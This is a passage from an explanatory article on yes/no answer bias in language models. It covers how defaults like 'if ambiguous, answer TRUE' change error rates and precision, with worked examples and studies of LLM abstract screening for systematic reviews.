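Huang also had each model rate how acceptable the two courses were, on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The difference between the ratings gives a stance, θ, for each dilemma without any yes/no question. The bias turned out to be largest where θ was near zero, meaning that the model was nearly undecided, and it almost vanished where the model had a firm view. A simple formula describes the pattern:

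p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The bias shifts the model's stance by m in either direction, and s sets how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its stance changes. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) has a p₊ of 0.73 and a p₋ of 0.27, so b is 0.46. At θ = 0.8, the same shift gives 0.99 and 0.95, so b is only 0.04, because the model already endorses the course firmly.

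A test made up of clear cases can miss a bias that decides many of the unclear ones, which are the cases a tie-breaking default addresses. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both showed little bias on average. GPT-5.4-mini was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its low average is fairly good evidence that it had little bias. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three. The fitted formula showed two sizeable shifts in its answers, one toward "no" and one toward the first option, which its firm answers on the other dilemmas had mostly hidden.

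Reasoning reduced some of these effects. A reasoning budget moved Sonnet 4.5's overall b 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place. Luna's overall b stayed near −0.08 at all three effort settings, while its verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, so the improvement would not have shown up in the ordinary test. Models also did not always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of requests.

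Finally, Huang let the models state their decisions in free text and had two judge models from different families record which course they had chosen. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite decisions. The decisions also agreed well with the graded stances (a median correlation of 0.87). The models could therefore reach a decision without a yes/no code, and much of the inconsistency seems to come from the code. But the high rate of commitment doesn't show that the dilemmas were clear, since a model can commit to an answer on a case where sensible people disagree, and at least one of the 12 free-text prompts began "You must decide."

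### Why studies disagree about the direction

Published findings differ on whether models lean toward yes or no. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Five models classified legal texts, first by choosing between two named options ("Valid" or "Void") and then by answering yes/no questions about the first option. In English, every model rejected the first option more often when asked the yes/no questions. GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 when both options were named, but answered "no" 2,145 times to the yes/no questions. There was no clear pattern in German and Polish.

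Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The evidence for the agreement case comes from questions such as "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where four of the five models said "no" more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral form. But "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, which was the first option, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of times the models picked that option. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, more than the 1,265 times it had picked the second option but far fewer than the 2,129 times it had picked the first.

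Treating Braun's "agree" and "disagree" questions as a flip pair gives a different result. The published English counts yield b = −0.02 for GPT-4o and between +0.20 and +0.30 for the other four models, which lean toward "yes". However, models endorsed the first option less often in both yes/no forms than in the neutral form, perhaps because it always came first in the neutral form. Braun also notes that the additional "no" answers were often correct.

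In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of answers fell on the supporting side, but only 60.7% of yes/no answers expressed support. Support was also lower than on the scale when the labels were the digits 1 and 0 (65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did), so the word "no" can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that a 6 out of 10 counts as support on the scale, while a model may say "yes" only when its support is stronger. The data don't show which format gives the truer answer on questions of value.

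Lu and colleagues then had the models judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, and compared the answers with human ratings. The graded answers, 39.9% of them positive, showed no consistent bias relative to people. With the neutral letters K and L, only 24.6% were positive. Asked "is this headline positive?", the models said "yes" to 23.2% of headlines, and asked "is this headline negative?", they said "no" to 59.3%. Treated as a flip pair, these results give b = −0.36, a clear lean toward "no". However, "no" is a sensible answer to both questions when a headline is neither positive nor negative, even though the prompt defined "no" as the opposite sentiment. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from the lack of a middle category.

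Questions with a known answer avoid some of these difficulties. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests 29 models on 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". A typical prompt says that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be there. The paper measures bias as accuracy on questions whose answer is yes minus accuracy on questions whose answer is no. Like b, this is +1 for a model that always says "yes" and −1 for one that always says "no".

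The direction of the bias depended on the model. Qwen3 0.6B leaned toward "yes" (+0.84) and Gemma 4 e2b toward "no" (−0.66). The larger Claude Opus 4.7 leaned toward "no" (−0.25) and Sonnet 4.6 toward "yes" (+0.10), both less strongly. The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family, where the 4-billion-parameter model leaned toward "no" (−0.57), the 8-billion one toward "yes" (+0.28) and the 14-billion one toward "no" (−0.39). Only nine of the 29 models got more than half right on both kinds of question. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where possible, so these figures describe quick answers.

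The wording of a question could override a model's usual tendency to answer "yes" or "no". Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 23.5% of the time when asked "Is it incorrect that...?" and 84.5% of the time when asked "Is it not correct that...?", and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. People often use the second form to invite agreement, so "yes" may have meant "yes, it is correct". The scoring counted that as an error, but it looks more like a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question than a bias.

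Similar phrasing may explain why another study of classification found mostly the opposite of Braun's result. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models yes/no questions about cases in law, finance and medicine. Accuracy was mostly higher when the right answer was "yes", which suggests a lean toward "yes", although Microsoft's two Phi models were partial exceptions. Many of the questions were statements with an invitation to agree, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", whereas Braun's basic form was a plain question. Each case had more than 50 versions, and no model answered every version of any case correctly. That is a demanding standard, but average accuracy on individual questions was also only 52% to 61%.

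A model's lean toward yes or no also depends on what it knows. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted factual questions by whether each of four models knew the answer, had it wrong or didn't know. They then compared plain yes/no questions with versions offering two written-out answers. The yes/no form usually produced a stronger lean toward "no", especially when the model didn't know the answer. Adding relevant text to the prompt reduced the effect.

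An "unanswerable" option usually reduced it too. Song and colleagues found that, among questions outside GPT-4o's knowledge whose right answer was yes, 62% of its "no" answers changed to "unanswerable", compared with 34% of its "yes" answers. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 94% and 30%. So under an always-answer rule, many of these models' "no" answers meant something like "I don't know". A model with this bias will tend to answer FALSE when a prompt asks whether a document shows some property and the relevant pages are missing, unless missing evidence counts as a reason for TRUE, as it did in the question about the veterans' contracts.

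Song and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step usually strengthened the lean toward "no", but in Huang's study reasoning weakened most of the large effects. Song's models were older, mostly small, and prompted to reason, whereas Huang's had a built-in reasoning mode. The studies also measured different things, on different kinds of questions. Neither supports a general rule that reasoning removes answer bias.

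Huang's detailed split into word, position and verdict comes from moral dilemmas, and one of Lu and colleagues' two experiments also concerned values. A model may be undecided about a dilemma because two principles conflict, which is different from lacking the page that would settle a factual question. The studies of factual questions don't separate all three effects, and most of them used small or older models. All of these studies relied mainly on the words "yes" and "no", and a pull toward "no" may not carry over to FALSE. Huang's three components therefore still need to be tested in factual TRUE-or-FALSE classification.

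Even among factual tasks, a model's lean toward yes or no in one setting doesn't reliably predict its lean in another. Bhatt and Ivanova fitted a correction to one combination of model, dataset and prompt, then changed one of the three and applied the same correction. They counted it as a success if it achieved at least 80% of the improvement that a correction fitted to the new combination would have brought. It succeeded in 22% of cases with a new dataset, and in only about 10% with a new model or a new prompt. A developer who wants to know whether a default will offset a model's lean or add to it therefore has to measure that lean with the model, prompt and kind of items that the finished program will use.

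## How "if ambiguous, answer TRUE" changes the error rates

If the model follows the instruction exactly, answering TRUE on every ambiguous case and changing no other answers, the effect on false positives and false negatives depends on how many positives and how many negatives are ambiguous.

Let a₁ be the share of truly positive items that the model treats as ambiguous, and a₀ the share of truly negative items that it treats as ambiguous. Let s be the share of positives that it answers TRUE on clear evidence, and f the share of negatives that it answers TRUE because it wrongly takes the evidence to be clear. Finally, let t be the chance that an ambiguous item gets the answer TRUE. Then

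sensitivity = s + a₁t

false positive rate = f + a₀t

"If ambiguous, answer TRUE" sets t to 1, and "if ambiguous, answer FALSE" sets it to 0. Without either instruction, t depends on the model's answer bias. Raising t can't lower the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so a default of TRUE never removes a true positive or a false positive.

One common way to judge the trade is to add sensitivity and specificity:

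sensitivity + specificity = 1 + s − f + t(a₁ − a₀)

The sum rises with t only if a₁ is larger than a₀, meaning that positives are ambiguous more often than negatives. That held for the imaginary model leaning toward FALSE, where the default changed the verdict on about 17% of advertisements and 11% of other posts. It did not hold for the model leaning toward TRUE, where the default changed the verdict on about 6% of advertisements and 20% of other posts.

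Dong and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the starting point when they used training to lower a model's threshold for acting. They pushed the model's internal activations toward acting, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. Accuracy rose on benchmarks where the original model acted too rarely and fell on those where it acted too often.

### A worked example

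In an example set of 1,000 items, 100 are positive. One fifth of each class is ambiguous (20 positives and 180 negatives), and the model judges every clear case correctly. So s is 0.80, f is 0, and a₁ and a₀ are both 0.20.

| Answer on ambiguous items | True positives | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always FALSE | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 100% |
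| Always TRUE | 100 | 180 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 36% |
| A coin flip | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |

Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.80 in every row because a₁ equals a₀. Precision differs so much because negatives outnumber positives by nine to one, among the ambiguous items as well as overall. Defaulting to TRUE finds 20 more positives and adds 180 false alarms.

Precision falls as positives become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 items are positive, the default of TRUE produces 10 true positives and 198 false positives, so precision is about 5%. If 500 are positive, it produces 500 true positives and 100 false positives, and precision is 83%. A similar drop occurs in real literature screening, and a test set split evenly between positives and negatives would not reveal it.

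The model's guesses on ambiguous items may be somewhat more accurate than the coin flip assumes. Suppose that, without a default, it answers TRUE to 70% of the ambiguous positives and 30% of the ambiguous negatives. It then gets 94 true positives and 54 false positives, so sensitivity and specificity are both 0.94, and their sum is higher than in any row of the table. A fixed default discards the information in those guesses. This favours an always-answer rule without a default, as long as the forced guesses are better than chance.

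Some medical tests have an official "equivocal" range, so their results can show how a default changes error rates in real data. The MeMed BV blood test gives a score from 0 to 100 for how likely an infection is to be bacterial, and scores from 35 to 65 count as equivocal. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test* (Moola, Carrol and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of the test, then repeated the analysis with every equivocal result counted as bacterial. Sensitivity rose from 91% to 92%, while specificity fell from 92% to 82%.

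That comparison probably understates the gain in sensitivity, because the main analysis seems to have left equivocal results out instead of counting them as negative. If so, the drop in specificity implies that about 11% of the non-bacterial infections had equivocal scores. If the same was true of the bacterial ones, which fits the reported figures, counting equivocal results as negative would have given a sensitivity of about 81% and a specificity of about 93%. Compared with that, defaulting to "bacterial" gains about 11 points of sensitivity and loses about 11 of specificity. Dropping the unclear cases from any test set before measuring a default will similarly understate what the default gains.

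The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a six-cell table that statisticians can use to avoid this confusion. The table counts positive, negative and inconclusive results separately for patients with and without the condition. Dividing each group's inconclusive count by the number of patients in that group gives a₁ for patients with the condition and a₀ for those without it.

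### When the default pays

Whether 20 more positives are worth 180 false alarms depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the share of positives among the ambiguous items, c(FP) the cost of a false positive and c(FN) the cost of a false negative. For an ambiguous item, answering TRUE has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c(FP), and answering FALSE has an expected cost of q × c(FN). TRUE is cheaper when

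q > c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN))

This is the standard rule of decision theory. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* with a school deciding whether to support a student who may drop out. If giving unnecessary support is a loss of 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out is a loss of 1,000, the school should offer support whenever the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

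In the worked example, 20 of the 200 ambiguous items are positive, so q is 0.10. Defaulting to TRUE is better only if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm. With 10 positives in 1,000 items, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as harmful. The threshold is the number of ambiguous negatives divided by the number of ambiguous positives.

Whether the default is justified depends on the share of positives among the ambiguous items, which can differ a lot from the share among all items. If half of the 100 positives but only a tenth of the 900 negatives were ambiguous, there would be 50 ambiguous positives and 90 ambiguous negatives. A miss would then only have to be 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the default. So the default can't be ruled out just because positives are rare.

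The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the flag. If someone reads each flagged post for a minute, the 180 false alarms take three hours, or nine minutes for each additional positive, which may be worthwhile. If a flag leads to a cancelled contract with little review, each false alarm does far more harm. The harm also grows when reviewers get so many false alarms that they stop reading carefully.

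The expected loss changes linearly as t goes from 0 to 1, so one of the two fixed defaults is always at least as good as a coin flip. A model whose guesses are better than chance can do better than both defaults. With the 70% and 30% figures above, letting the model guess gives the lowest expected loss when a miss is between about 4 and 21 times as bad as a false alarm. Defaulting to TRUE is best only when that ratio is above 21, instead of above 9.

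A model still trades one error against the other when the prompt doesn't say how bad each one is. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models 1,248 versions of written medical cases. In separate queries, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. From the two answers, they estimated the relative weight on each error that best explained each model's decisions. When the prompt specified no weights, the models acted as if a missed emergency was worse than an unnecessary referral, but how much worse varied considerably between models and between reasoning settings.

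### When TRUE means "safe", and when checks add up

The same instruction has the opposite effect on safety if the question is reversed. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 items are dangerous and 900 are harmless, with one fifth of each ambiguous as before. If the question is "Is this item dangerous?", a default of TRUE catches all 100 dangerous items and wrongly flags 180 harmless ones. If the question is "Is this item safe?", the same default approves all 900 harmless items and 20 dangerous ones.

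The usual scores can hide this. For the question about safety, the harmless items are the positives, so sensitivity is 1.00 and precision is 98% (900 of 920). Only the false positive rate of 0.20 shows that one dangerous item in five gets through. By the cost rule, the default of TRUE is better here only if approving a dangerous item is less than nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A developer who copies "if ambiguous, answer TRUE" from one prompt to another has to check what TRUE means in each.

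Running several checks on the same item raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a program runs 20 different checks on each item and flags the item if any check returns TRUE. If each check has a false positive rate of 5% and the errors are independent, a clean item passes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the program flags 64% of clean items. At 1% per check, it would flag only 18%. A default that raises the rate per check from 1% to 5% therefore adds 46 percentage points to the share of clean items flagged, compared with 4 points for a single check. Keeping the total at 5% would require a rate of about 0.26% per check.

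Real checks are rarely independent. An item with vague wording is likely to be ambiguous under several rules, so the false alarms will tend to fall on the same items. In the extreme case, all 20 checks raise false alarms on the same items, and the program flags only 5% of clean items. The true figure will usually lie between 5% and 64%.

### What the instruction changes in practice

The analysis above assumes that the instruction affects only ambiguous cases, but the model has to identify those cases, and its classification may differ from that of the person who wrote the prompt. It may treat the café's "Finally got the glaze right" as a plainly personal remark, in which case the default never applies. The instruction may also lead it to treat posts as ambiguous when people find them clear.

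Small models, at least, are poor at noticing missing information. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters on decision problems that included a probability question and the costs of both errors. In half of the cases, they replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Worked examples or step-by-step reasoning raised the larger models' accuracy, but never above 87%. The study removed information about costs, not about the item being judged, but a default for ambiguous cases also depends on the model noticing that information is missing.

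The instruction could affect the verdicts in four ways, each with its own pattern of errors.

| Effect of the instruction | Verdicts that change | Effect on the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Settles ties only | FALSE becomes TRUE, but only on items that informed people also find unclear | Both rates rise, by no more than a₁ and a₀ |
| Widens the ambiguous class | FALSE also becomes TRUE on clear negatives that the model now regards as unclear | More false positives, often with little gain in sensitivity |
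| Moves the whole threshold | FALSE becomes TRUE on every item close enough to the old threshold, whether or not people find it unclear | Both rates rise, while d' stays about the same |
| Has no effect | None, apart from random variation between runs | No change |

Treating more cases as ambiguous can add false positives without adding any true positives. If the instruction in the worked example makes the model treat two fifths of the negatives as ambiguous instead of one fifth, false positives double to 360 and precision falls from 36% to 22%. Sensitivity can't improve because it was already 1.00.

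The table's effects can overlap. If the ambiguous items are exactly those with middling evidence, answering TRUE to all of them is the same as lowering the threshold to the bottom of that range. The log-probabilities of TRUE and FALSE help distinguish the effects. An instruction that only settles ties should not change the scores of clear items, whereas a shift of the whole threshold moves every score toward TRUE, even when the verdict stays the same. Changed verdicts on clear items, which also occur in safety judging, are evidence that the instruction does more than settle ties.

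A larger effect on uncertain items doesn't prove that an instruction settles only ties. *AMEL* (2026) measured how earlier messages in a conversation changed models' yes/no judgments. Before adding those messages, the study gave each item to each model ten times to see how much its answers varied. The messages had a standardised effect of 0.36 on the most uncertain items and 0.15 on items where the model had given the same answer all ten times. Shifting all scores equally would produce a similar pattern, because a small shift changes many answers near the threshold and few far from it. This evidence is only indirect, because earlier messages are not a tie-breaking default.

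### Instructions that have little effect

Some prompts don't shift a model's answers at all. In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) told the models in an added sentence that wrongly guessing one class had worse consequences than wrongly guessing the other. They tested GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama-3.2-3B on judging whether sentences were grammatical and whether medical abstracts supported a claim.

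With the abstracts, the sentence warning against misses left GPT-4o-mini's precision and recall unchanged. It did work on the grammar task, where GPT-4o-mini found about 93% of the acceptable sentences instead of 88%, though its precision fell from 91% to 87%. The sentence warning against false positives failed everywhere. It even made Llama worse at the grammar task, lowering recall from 55% to 46% and precision from 87% to 76%. This implies that Llama accepted fewer good sentences and more bad ones, which a shift in threshold alone could not produce. Both models are old and one is very small, but the results show that adding a warning doesn't guarantee the intended change in errors.

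Stating a precise threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), open models had to give or withhold an answer, and one test supplied both a threshold and the probability that the answer was right. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold that the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models actually applied rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and the one that the Tulu 3 models applied fell. The models followed the rule better in an abstract version that had no question to answer. Some of them may have relied more on their own assessment of the answer than on the supplied probability.

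More capable models follow such instructions better. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues told the models that missing an emergency was from 100 times less serious to 100 times more serious than an unnecessary referral. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so with reasoning switched on, but barely responded to them without it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the ratios required. Stating the probability threshold directly instead of the ratio gave similar results.

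In the other study, by Yamin and colleagues, the smaller models often acted against their own estimates. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The stated probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned the consequences of errors, although the evidence was the same. Adding "missing one is much worse" to a prompt may therefore change the model's estimate of how likely an item is to be positive, as well as how it uses that estimate. With step-by-step reasoning, three of the six models became fairly consistent, and only 5% to 8% of their decisions contradicted the stated probability.

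### Instructions that move the threshold too far

When a prompt does have an effect, it seems to act mostly on the threshold, as in the safety prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested. Adding a fallback for uncertain cases to explicit prompts made models more willing to refuse, but replacing vague prompts with explicit ones did too, lowering average c by about as much (from 0.506 to 0.435).

Even in the prompts that prioritized refusing, the fallback was to ask a clarifying question when the user's intent was unclear. The fall in c therefore can't simply result from models obeying an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Longer and more cautious wording may move the threshold regardless of which answer the fallback names.

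The best evidence on how far a threshold can move comes from Laubrock's test in which the prompt told the model what share of the texts were AI texts. In the 14 comparisons where the model did not give nearly all texts the same answer, raising that share from 20% to 80% reliably moved the threshold (c) in all 14 and d' in only 3. Swapping the order of the two answer options also moved c, by an average of 0.78 across all comparisons, not just those 14. A developer who adds a default and reorders the options at the same time therefore can't tell which change altered the verdicts.

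The correct effect of the stated share can also be calculated, which shows whether the models overreact. Raising the share from 20% to 80% changes the odds that a text is by an AI from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds for every text by 16. The six base models reacted too weakly, with average factors between about 1.2 and 4. After training as assistants, five of the six reacted too strongly, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000.

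An instruction meant only for doubtful texts could also reverse the verdict on clear ones if the model reacts to it strongly enough. If a model puts the odds that a text is human-written at 1,000 to 1, multiplying the odds for "AI" by 16 leaves the verdict unchanged, but multiplying them by 50,000 reverses it.

The exact factors should be treated with some caution. In the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share first in the sentence lowered the factor from about 42,000 to about 270. Assistant models also give more extreme scores in general. Relative to the ordinary differences between texts of the same kind, they reacted more strongly than the base models in five of six families, but by much less than the raw factors suggest. Laubrock's sentence also gave information about the items by stating how common AI texts were, whereas a tie-breaking default only states what to answer.

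### When the evidence points the wrong way

A default answer can't help a model that mistakes signs of a negative for signs of a positive. Several of Laubrock's models had a negative d', meaning they tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On newspaper articles, the assistant version of Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01.

With bell curves of equal width and a threshold halfway between them, such a model would flag 31% of the AI texts and 69% of the human ones. If a default of "AI" lowered the threshold by one standard deviation, the model would flag 69% of the AI texts and 93% of the human ones. The lower threshold catches more AI texts, but at every threshold the model flags a larger share of the human texts than of the AI texts. A default of "human" would reduce false accusations but would not make a flag more informative.

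A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the newspaper articles almost perfectly, so the texts differed enough to be told apart. Correctly labelled examples in the prompt helped some models use such differences. On short chat messages, 16 examples reliably raised d' in eight of eleven cases, although d' stayed below zero for the assistant versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.

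## Literature screening: prompts that lean toward "include"

In a systematic review, reviewers try to find every study relevant to a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combine the results. A broad search of databases returns hundreds or thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. Reviewers first read only the title and abstract of each record and mark it "include" or "exclude". They then read the full text of the included papers and decide again.

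Because of that second reading, screeners lean toward "include". If they include an irrelevant paper, someone reads it and drops it, but if they exclude a relevant one, nobody looks at it again and its results never reach the review. By the rule for ambiguous cases, a screener should therefore include a doubtful record even if it is probably irrelevant. Human screeners still miss some relevant papers. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in which single screeners had a sensitivity of 87%, rising to 97% when two people screened each abstract. Cochrane, known for rigorous medical reviews, requires 99% sensitivity from tools that replace human screeners, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, though some studies accept 95%.

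### A lean in five strengths

Sanghera and colleagues tested how far a prompt can push a model toward "include". They repeated the searches behind all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of Cochrane's database, which gave them 119,695 records with abstracts. They counted a record as eligible if the original reviewers had finally included it, which was true of 271 records. Six models received each review's title and criteria and had to answer "include" or "exclude". One prompt described the task neutrally, and four others added a mild, moderate, heavy or extreme bias toward inclusion. A control prompt gave the model only each record's title.

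The researchers compared the prompts on 800 records, which included the 271 eligible records plus 23 ineligible records from each review. A stronger bias in the prompt led the models to include more records, which raised sensitivity and tended to lower precision. For most models, the researchers chose the prompt with the best balanced accuracy, but for GPT-3.5 they chose the "heavy" prompt because it missed no eligible records. The last two columns of the table show discrimination (d') and threshold (c), calculated from the published rates.

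| Model | Bias in chosen prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | heavy | 1.000 | 0.393 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 0.871 | 0.675 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | extreme | 0.911 | 0.896 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | heavy | 0.760 | 0.943 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 0.819 | 0.966 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | extreme | 0.605 | 0.975 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

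Apart from Llama 3, the models were about equally good at telling eligible records from ineligible ones, but their thresholds differed by up to 2.4 standard deviations. The strength of the bias in the prompt was a poor predictor of a model's threshold. GPT-4 was still reluctant to include records under the "extreme" prompt, while Llama 3 leaned toward inclusion even when the prompt didn't favor it. Three human researchers who screened the same records had a d' of about 2.4 and a c of 0.5 to 0.6, so they too leaned toward "exclude" on this measure, despite the convention of including doubtful records.

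Some of these figures are uncertain. The values for GPT-3.5 depend on the usual adjustment for a hit rate of 1. The paper also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.857 for GPT-4, but the model's sensitivity and specificity average 0.790, and the rest of its row is consistent with those values. If the researchers used the wrong figure to choose GPT-4's best prompt, "extreme" may not have been the best one.

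GPT-4's sensitivity was not always low. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* that another team got a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 85.2% from the same version of GPT-4 on ten other reviews. That team had tuned its prompt on samples from one of the ten reviews, according to the Vector Institute's *Leveraging Large Language Models for More Efficient Systematic Reviews in Medicine*.

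The program's code also defaulted to "include" when a model repeatedly returned an error, a content warning or an unreadable reply, so that a technical failure could not exclude an eligible record. Frequent failures would therefore make a model look more sensitive and less specific than it was.

Wording is also a coarse way to set a threshold. Luo, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Ordinal Response Elicitation for Systematic Review Screening with GPT*, asked for a score instead of a verdict and set the cut-off afterwards. Including studies that scored seven or higher gave sensitivity and specificity of about 80%, and a cut-off based on the mean score raised sensitivity to nearly 100%.

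The models Sanghera tested date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the same prompts on newer ones. We therefore don't know how strongly a current model would respond to the "heavy" or "extreme" prompt.

### From 800 records to 119,695

When Sanghera and colleagues ran the chosen prompts on all the records, GPT-3.5's precision fell from 0.458 on the small set to 0.004 on the full one, because the share of eligible records fell from 34% to 0.23%. Its specificity rose slightly, to 0.419. GPT-3.5 found all 271 eligible records but also included about 69,000 ineligible ones.

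GPT-3.5's screening was more useful than its precision of 0.004 suggests, because it removed about 50,000 records without losing an eligible one. Reviewers who then screened the remaining abstracts themselves would save about 42% of the work. GPT-4o left only about 6,400 records but missed 26 eligible ones. Using GPT-3.5 instead would recover those 26 but add roughly 2,400 false positives for each one.

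The perfect sensitivity should also be treated with some caution. Both sets contained the same 271 eligible records, and the researchers had picked GPT-3.5's prompt because it found all of them. The larger test therefore added evidence only about ineligible records. A model that misses 1% of eligible records would still find all 271 about 7% of the time.

The scoring also counts some reasonable inclusions as mistakes. A record counted as eligible only if the original reviewers kept it after reading the full text. Those reviewers had a precision of 0.235 at the abstract stage, so they later dropped about three of every four records they had kept. Some of the dropped records presumably had abstracts that left their eligibility unclear. A model following the instruction "if unclear, include" would be correct to keep those records, but the scoring would count each one as a false positive.

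### When two screeners disagree

Sanghera and colleagues also combined screeners in pairs. A parallel pair keeps a record if either screener includes it, and a pair in series keeps it only if both do. When the two screeners disagree, the tie-breaking default is in effect "include" in parallel and "exclude" in series.

On the full set, four parallel pairs of models found every eligible record. All four included GPT-3.5 with the "heavy" prompt, which already found every eligible record alone, so its partner could only add false positives. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were a more useful pair. In parallel they found 93.7% of the eligible records, compared with 90.4% for GPT-4o alone. This added nine studies and about 400 false positives, or fewer than 50 for each extra study. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude in series correctly removed 99% of the records but found only 69% of the eligible ones.

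When two models screen papers in parallel and either one can include a paper, the pair keeps everything the more lenient model accepts. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, when they screened for studies of AI-based test generation conducted in the software industry. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim of relevance to industry as proof that a study had taken place there. Keeping every paper that either Gemini or GPT-4.1-mini accepted would have left 228 of 445 papers, whereas a person kept 33. The researchers added a third model and required all three to agree, which left 43.

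### High sensitivity without a request for it

A prompt can produce very high sensitivity without an instruction to favour inclusion. Adam and colleagues wrote 515 prompts and tested each with two Llama 3 models and Mistral Large on four medical reviews, all published after the models' training data ended. The prompts differed in how much information they included about the review, from none to its full selection criteria.

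The most sensitive prompt contained only "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and the required answer format. It found 98.8% of the eligible papers but had a specificity of only 8.7%. The next two prompts had sensitivities of 98.3% and 98.2% and specificities of 4.6% and 7.3%. None of the three gave the selection criteria or mentioned doubtful cases. A program that includes 95% of records at random would have a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 5%, so these prompts did barely better than chance. Adam and colleagues estimate that screening with the first prompt would save about one week of the 67 that an average review takes.

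Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are reasonably high. The prompt with the best F1 listed the criteria and told the model to include papers "only if they definitively match the inclusion criteria". Its sensitivity was 72.2% and its specificity 66.1%. The strict wording may not explain this result, since the runner-up listed the criteria without any such demand and did almost as well, with a sensitivity of 76.7% and a specificity of 62.2%. Demanding a definite match may have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity by about four points each, but this is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in other ways.

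Including the criteria made a larger difference. Prompts with criteria had an average specificity of 52.9%, compared with 27.6% for prompts with no information about the review, while average sensitivity was only slightly lower (79.9%, compared with 84.5%). A change of threshold alone would be unlikely to raise specificity so much while lowering sensitivity so little, so the criteria probably helped the models distinguish relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

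The third-place prompt shows how easy it is to leave out a tie-breaking default. It told the model to include papers only if they "clearly meet" the inclusion criteria and to exclude them only if they "definitively match" the exclusion criteria. Many papers do neither, and the prompt had no rule for them. Its sensitivity was 75.6% and its specificity 59.6%, close to the runner-up's.

None of these prompts would suit a medical review that relied on the model alone. The ones with the best F1 missed about a quarter of the relevant papers, and the most sensitive ones excluded almost no papers. The three models were fairly old when the study appeared, so the comparison between prompts is more informative than the absolute figures.

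### Keeping every "maybe"

In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for 294 records on treatments for brittle bone disease. "Maybe" meant that the record gave too little information to exclude it confidently. All records marked "yes" or "maybe" went on to full-text screening.

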